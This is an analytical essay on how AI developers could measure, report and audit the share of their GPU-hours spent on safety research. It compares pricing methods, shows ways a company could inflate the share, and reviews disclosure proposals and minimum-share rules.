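The last two rows divide the value of what the company gave up by the amount it paid, which are different quantities. Calculated the same way, capability work would have a share of 240%. The 26.7% figure also counts 40,000 gap hours at $6 each, although they displaced nothing. A reader can catch the mixing of quantities by asking for the shares of all categories, including unused capacity if the total covers it, and checking that they add up to 100%.

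### Why a higher price need not raise the share

With any consistent method,

safety share = Σ (safety hours × price) / Σ (all hours × price).

If every hour has the same price, that price doesn't affect safety's reported share. The share is 10.0%, the same as safety's share of the hours used, whether an hour is valued at $2, $6 or $0.10. It changes only if safety hours and capability hours have different average prices.

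Shadow pricing creates such a difference because half of the safety hours in the example are worth $6 each and the other half almost nothing, while every capability hour is worth $6. Moving from average cost to shadow prices therefore raises the reported value of safety research from $160,000 to $244,000 but lowers its share. Doubling the assumed value of the waiting jobs to $12 an hour would leave the share at 5.3% but raise the mixed figure in the fifth row from 13.6% to 26.9%.

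Shadow prices can also raise the share. Suppose safety teams do most of their testing just before releases, when demand for chips is high, so that 70,000 of their 80,000 hours are contested. If only three-quarters of capability hours are contested, safety's share at shadow prices is 11.4%, slightly more than its share of the hours.

A company could reasonably price safety and capability jobs differently if they run on different chips. But a developer that can move chips freely between uses has little reason to price safety hours separately. Anthropic's IPO filing, which Gan quotes, describes the company's compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, customers and internal use.

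### What a single percentage leaves out

The table below changes the example cluster in three ways and leaves the capability jobs as they were.

| Change | Marginal cost for gap hours | All hours at $2 | Hours used |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 3.6% | 8.9% | 10.0% |
| All reserved safety jobs move into gaps | 0.4% | 8.9% | 10.0% |
| Safety jobs fill every gap | 4.1% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| The developer cancels all gap jobs | 3.3% | 3.3% | 4.0% |

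In the second row, the safety teams have lost every guaranteed chip, but the average-cost share and the hour share do not change.

If capability jobs took over the 30,000 released hours, total use would rise to 830,000 hours and safety's share of hours would fall slightly, to 9.6%. At shadow prices, its share would fall much further, to about 1.5%, provided that the moved jobs ran in gaps nobody else wanted.

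The marginal share has the opposite weakness. When safety jobs fill every gap, they use 180,000 hours instead of 80,000, but the share rises by only half a percentage point. Cancelling all the gap jobs barely lowers it either. Someone using this share to track the amount of safety research would miss most of these changes.

A low safety share at shadow prices may mean that the safety teams did little research, or that they did a lot of it when demand for computing capacity was low.

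A percentage also doesn't show how much compute safety research gets. In Gan's scenario, a developer's compute doubles every six months, so a constant 5% share supports twice as much safety research after six months. Safety research can grow even when its share falls. If the example cluster doubled its used hours and safety's share dropped from 10% to 8%, safety teams would have 128,000 hours, 60% more than before. The share of hours doesn't account for chip speed either.

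### Ways to raise the share without more research

A developer under pressure to report a high safety share can relabel jobs. Suppose it reclassifies 40,000 reserved hours as safety research because they were used to train a model to follow instructions more reliably. Safety's share of hours used rises from 10.0% to 15.0%. Under the marginal rule, it rises from 3.6% to 8.0%, because each reclassified hour adds $2 to the safety total, while each gap hour of genuine safety work adds only $0.10. The marginal rule therefore discourages developers from padding the share with spare hours but gives them more reason to reclassify reserved hours.

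Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a definition meant to hold up when companies reframe their work. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss some capability research. They note that the simplest robust definition would count everything an AI company does as capability work, but they accept a more complex one partly so that companies can use their remaining compute for safety. Such a definition suits a limit on capability research, but using it to calculate a safety share would probably understate safety work, since many experiments serve both purposes.

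The priority label can also be abused. Under the marginal rule, labeling the 50,000 gap hours "reserved" adds $95,000 to safety's cost and raises its share from 3.6% to 8.9%. If reserved capability jobs seldom need those chips, the label can change without any change in how the cluster runs. An auditor would have to check whether safety jobs really had reserved priority, for example by looking at whether they kept running at the busiest times.

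Changing the rule between years is even easier. Suppose the developer uses marginal cost for gap hours in the first year and reports 3.6%. In the second year it cuts reserved safety jobs to 20,000 hours a month and gap jobs to 40,000, so safety research falls by a quarter. But it also switches to average cost and reports 6.7%, nearly double the first year's share. Under marginal cost, the second-year share would have been 2.4%. Recalculating the first year at average cost would reveal the cut, because the share would then fall from 8.9% to 6.7%.

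A developer can inflate its reported safety share more easily when the reporting period is short. Anthropic's 6% estimate covered about a week, though there is no sign that the company did anything unusual in that week. In a typical week, the example cluster has about 23,300 unused hours. If the developer filled them with repeated evaluations just before a reporting date, it would pay about $2,300 for electricity and raise safety's share of that week's hours from 10% to 20%. The same evaluations would raise a monthly share to 12.6% and a yearly share to 10.2%.

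Frequent reporting would also help, because companies would have no special date to prepare for. *Publicly disclosing compute expenditure daily as a safety regulation* proposes daily publication of AI companies' compute spending. The post concedes that companies would be tempted to disguise spending on advanced AI as spending on other products, and relies on severe penalties for executives to prevent outright fraud. Companies reporting a safety share would instead be tempted to disguise other spending as safety spending, and daily publication would do nothing to prevent that.

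Some proposals set a maximum for capability research instead of a minimum for safety. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, judge such a cap about as good as, or slightly better than, a rule that companies may use only older models for AI research. Capability's share under a cap also depends on the total it is measured against. Capability jobs take 90% of the hours used on the example cluster. By filling the unused hours with safety jobs, the developer could lower that share to 80% without reducing capability work. If the total is practical capacity, capability's share is 80% from the start, and filling unused hours doesn't change it.

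### An audited disclosure of compute

In November 2026 Dean and Larsen published the most detailed plan so far for checking figures like these. They call it Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures, and it has four steps.

1. The company logs every job. An entry for research records the GPU-hours, the job's owner, the type of chip, the period in which it ran, its code and datasets, and any other jobs or AI agents it started.
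2. The company converts the hours to a common unit, such as the equivalent hours on an H100, and sorts the jobs into categories with a mixture of AI and human judgment. It also estimates how much compute was idle.
3. It publishes the result, perhaps every two weeks, with its conversion ratios, its method and an estimate of its error rate.
4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

Their illustration gives 64% of compute to capability research, 19% to serving customers and 2% to customer use that feeds back into training. Classifiers that check for misuse and research with minimal effect on capabilities take 4% each, and the remaining 7% is idle. The 4% for research only approximates the safety share. Dean and Larsen count work that advances both safety and capabilities as capability research, which makes the category narrower than safety research. However, some narrow product development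 can also count as non-capability work under Westover and Sheffield's scheme.

The idle category includes downtime, healthy spares and new racks not yet in service, so it mixes hours that jobs could have used with hours they could not. In this format, the report for the example cluster would show 72% for capability work, 8% for safety and 20% idle. Readers could not tell that half of the idle hours were available for more research.

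The table of log fields has no column for a job's priority or for preemption. An auditor might notice that a job ran in several short periods, but could not tell from those fields whether it had crashed or the scheduler had stopped it for a more important job. A developer could move all its safety research from reserved chips to spare capacity without changing the published percentages.

This omission makes sense given the plan's purpose. Dean and Larsen want to slow the development of the most capable AI. They estimate that capping capability research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year. For that purpose, an hour of capability research counts the same whether or not the scheduler could have interrupted it. Priority matters to people who read the disclosure as evidence of how firmly a company has committed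 chips to safety.

The plan does more to catch false labels. Each disclosure would describe a sample of non-capability projects (30, for example), chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. If a tenth of the compute in that category went to capability work, 30 independent draws would miss all of it only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). If the true figure were 2%, they would miss all of it about 55% of the time. Both calculations assume that an auditor who reads a misleading description will recognise it as misleading.

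Dean and Larsen say they are not very confident in any particular detail, and that their basic method would fail against a company determined to cheat. They think extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, the error is larger than the entire 4% share for non-capability research in their illustration. An audit with that error could establish that a company had cut capability research from 64% to 20%, but not that it had raised safety research from 4% to 6%.

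An auditor also has to know that the logs cover all of the developer's compute. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, distinguishes checking the compute that auditors can see from checking that no other compute is hidden. Omitting a cluster used for capability work would inflate the safety share by shrinking the reported total. If the developer in the example had left out a second cluster with 400,000 hours of capability work, its true share of hours used would be 6.7% instead of the reported 10.0%.

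The second check is probably easier than sorting jobs by purpose. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) quotes an earlier argument that compute suits regulation because it is quantifiable and "can be verified by external actors". The EU's AI Act already uses compute this way, presuming that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Gan cites work showing that cloud providers can tell training from inference, but notes that telling safety research from capability research is harder. Checking priority falls between the two in difficulty, since a scheduler records it automatically but the company decides what each level means.

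### Minimum shares

Several proposals would require companies to spend a fixed fraction of compute or money on safety. Besides OpenAI's 20% pledge, Gan lists a 2024 call by Bengio and colleagues to spend at least a third of AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

A more recent proposal ties the minimum to how capable the models are. In the LessWrong post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) asks companies to commit a quarter of their compute to safety by the time models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The share would rise as models improved further. ptd considers 25% plainly insufficient but achievable, and hopes it would set a precedent for stricter rules.

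The 25% is the midpoint of a range from nuclear power. According to ptd, safety often takes at least 20% to 30% of a nuclear plant's capital cost. The analogy supports counting reserved capacity. A plant's owner pays for a containment building to make the plant safe, and cannot remove it when demand for electricity is high. A company running safety jobs on chips it bought for something else has spent very little of its capital on safety.

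In the example cluster, filling every gap with safety work would not satisfy a 25% rule. A quarter of the cluster's practical capacity is 225,000 hours, but the reserved safety jobs and all the gaps together supply 180,000, so the developer would have to take at least 45,000 hours from capability jobs.

If the rule covers only research compute, and a third of the 720,000 capability hours go to serving customers, 480,000 hours of capability research remain. Safety jobs then need 160,000 hours to make up 25% of the research hours used. The developer could reach that share by running safety jobs for another 80,000 gap hours, which would cost $8,000 in electricity. This would take no hours from capability research, and the scheduler could interrupt 81% of the safety work.

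A rule that counted only guaranteed hours would prevent this, but it would give a company no credit for useful evaluations run on spare chips. Two minimums would work better, one for all safety hours and a lower one for reserved hours.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a minimum of 25% of compute for "transparent" safety research and 70% for serving outside customers. Companies could also meet the safety minimum by donating compute to safety nonprofits. Auditors would check that the company had published its results and code, with limited exceptions such as code that reveals a model's design. They would not have to decide whether an experiment was really about safety. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay the full cost but share the benefit with its competitors.

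Publication would also make padding easier to spot, because outsiders could see if a company had run the same evaluation a thousand times. But a company may keep its best models and methods out of experiments it has to publish, which would make the research less relevant. The AI Futures Project would therefore set the minimum at about 5% at first and raise it if the results were good.

On the example cluster, 5% of practical capacity is 45,000 hours. If the company published the work done in the 50,000 gap hours, those hours alone would meet that minimum, so the company could cancel every reserved safety job and still comply.

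The later minimums of 70% and 25% leave only 5% of compute for everything else. If the total included idle chips, a company with 7% idle could meet both only by filling some of the idle time, and preemptible safety jobs would be an easy way to fill it. But chips that are down or in new racks can't run jobs, so a workable rule would have to leave them out of the total.

### Reporting reserved, preemptible and unused hours separately

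A developer could avoid most of these problems by publishing the hours used to calculate the percentage. The disclosure for the example cluster would look like this.

| GPU-hours in the month | Safety | Capability | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reserved jobs | 30,000 | 720,000 | 750,000 |
| Preemptible jobs | 50,000 | 0 | 50,000 |
| Unused capacity | | | 100,000 |
| Maintenance, failures and spares | | | 100,000 |
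| Theoretical capacity | | | 1,000,000 |

Below the table, the developer would give its capacity cost rate ($2.00), the extra electricity cost ($0.10) and the number of gap hours that displaced other work (10,000 here). Readers could calculate the marginal, average-cost and hour shares from these figures. To calculate a share at shadow prices, they would also need to choose a price and know how many reserved hours were contested. If all the reserved safety jobs moved into gaps, the first row would show it immediately.

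Some operators already publish part of this. The University of Chicago reports that jobs on one of its clusters have used 77.7% of the available GPU-hours so far this year and 73.5% of all installed GPU-hours. The second figure is lower because the hardware was available only 94.6% of the time. The university warns that these figures measure how long GPUs were assigned to jobs, not how busy the GPUs were, and an AI developer should add the same warning to its own figures.

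An auditor would need more records than Dean and Larsen's log fields include.

| Record | What an auditor could check with it | Among Dean and Larsen's log fields? |
|---|---|---|
| Owner, chip type and running time | Hours used by each team | Yes |
| Code and datasets | Whether a job was safety research | Yes |
| Priority of each job, with any changes | Split between reserved and preemptible hours | No |
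| Each preemption and the job that caused it | Whether "reserved" jobs had real protection | No |
| Queue history | Gap hours that displaced other work | No |
| State of each node over time | Spares, repairs and unused capacity | No |
| Invoices and contracts | Capacity cost rate | No |

A safety job should count as "reserved" if an ordinary capability job cannot take its chips. Requiring that nothing could ever stop the job would exclude almost all work on Meta's research clusters, where, according to Kokolis and colleagues, the scheduler may preempt any job after its first two hours. Google's internal system has at least three levels of priority, so a company like Google might have to report more than two rows.

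Developers also need a rule for classifying spares. According to SemiAnalysis, a training job can restart after a node failure on an idle node, on chips taken from a lower-priority job, or on a node from the provider's spare pool. The same kind of chip could therefore have been recorded as unused, preemptible or spare in the month before the failure. Classifying each hour by what the chip did would settle most cases. If a safety job ran on a spare, the developer would count the hour as preemptible and add it to practical capacity so that the rows still matched the total.

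### Burden and confidentiality

Recording each job's priority should take little work, because a scheduler already needs it to select which job to stop. A company would copy two or three fields into the audit log to show each job's priority and the reason it stopped. Testing for displacement takes more work, but a company could test a random sample of days and report a range.

Classifying jobs by purpose will probably take the most work, and any safety share needs it, whether or not the share is split by priority. Westover and Sheffield treat activities that use little compute as negligible, so an auditor could concentrate on the few hundred largest jobs. But this could undercount safety research run in gaps, because that research may consist of many evaluations that are individually negligible but add up to most of the total.

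A developer also has legitimate reasons for secrecy, because job logs reveal code, datasets and research plans. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a way to limit what a verifier sees. Devices on the network record evidence of what ran, and the developer keeps that evidence. The verifier receives only signed hashes, short codes that would no longer match if the developer altered the records. Later the verifier picks a random part of the evidence, and the developer enters it into a secure system that releases only an agreed summary. This would suit parties that distrust each other, such as rival governments. For a yearly safety share, an auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement may be enough.

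Even the totals can be sensitive. Competitors could infer from a sudden fall in unused hours that a large training run had begun, and a persistent surplus could weaken the company's position when it next negotiates with a chip supplier. Reporting every two weeks reveals more than reporting every quarter, and a delay of a few months would make the figures less useful to rivals. But the public would then learn of a cut in safety research months after it happened. Lifland considers public disclosure desirable but less necessary than verification, so an auditor could see the figures promptly and the public later.

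A company may want to protect its capacity cost rate more than any other figure, because the rate would help suppliers and competitors estimate what the company pays for chips. A report on shares can leave it out. If all hours have the same rate, the rate cancels, and safety's share of cost equals its share of practical capacity, which is 8.9% in the example. If there are several kinds of chip, readers need only the ratios between their rates. The company could publish its hours and those ratios, and show the invoices only to the auditor.
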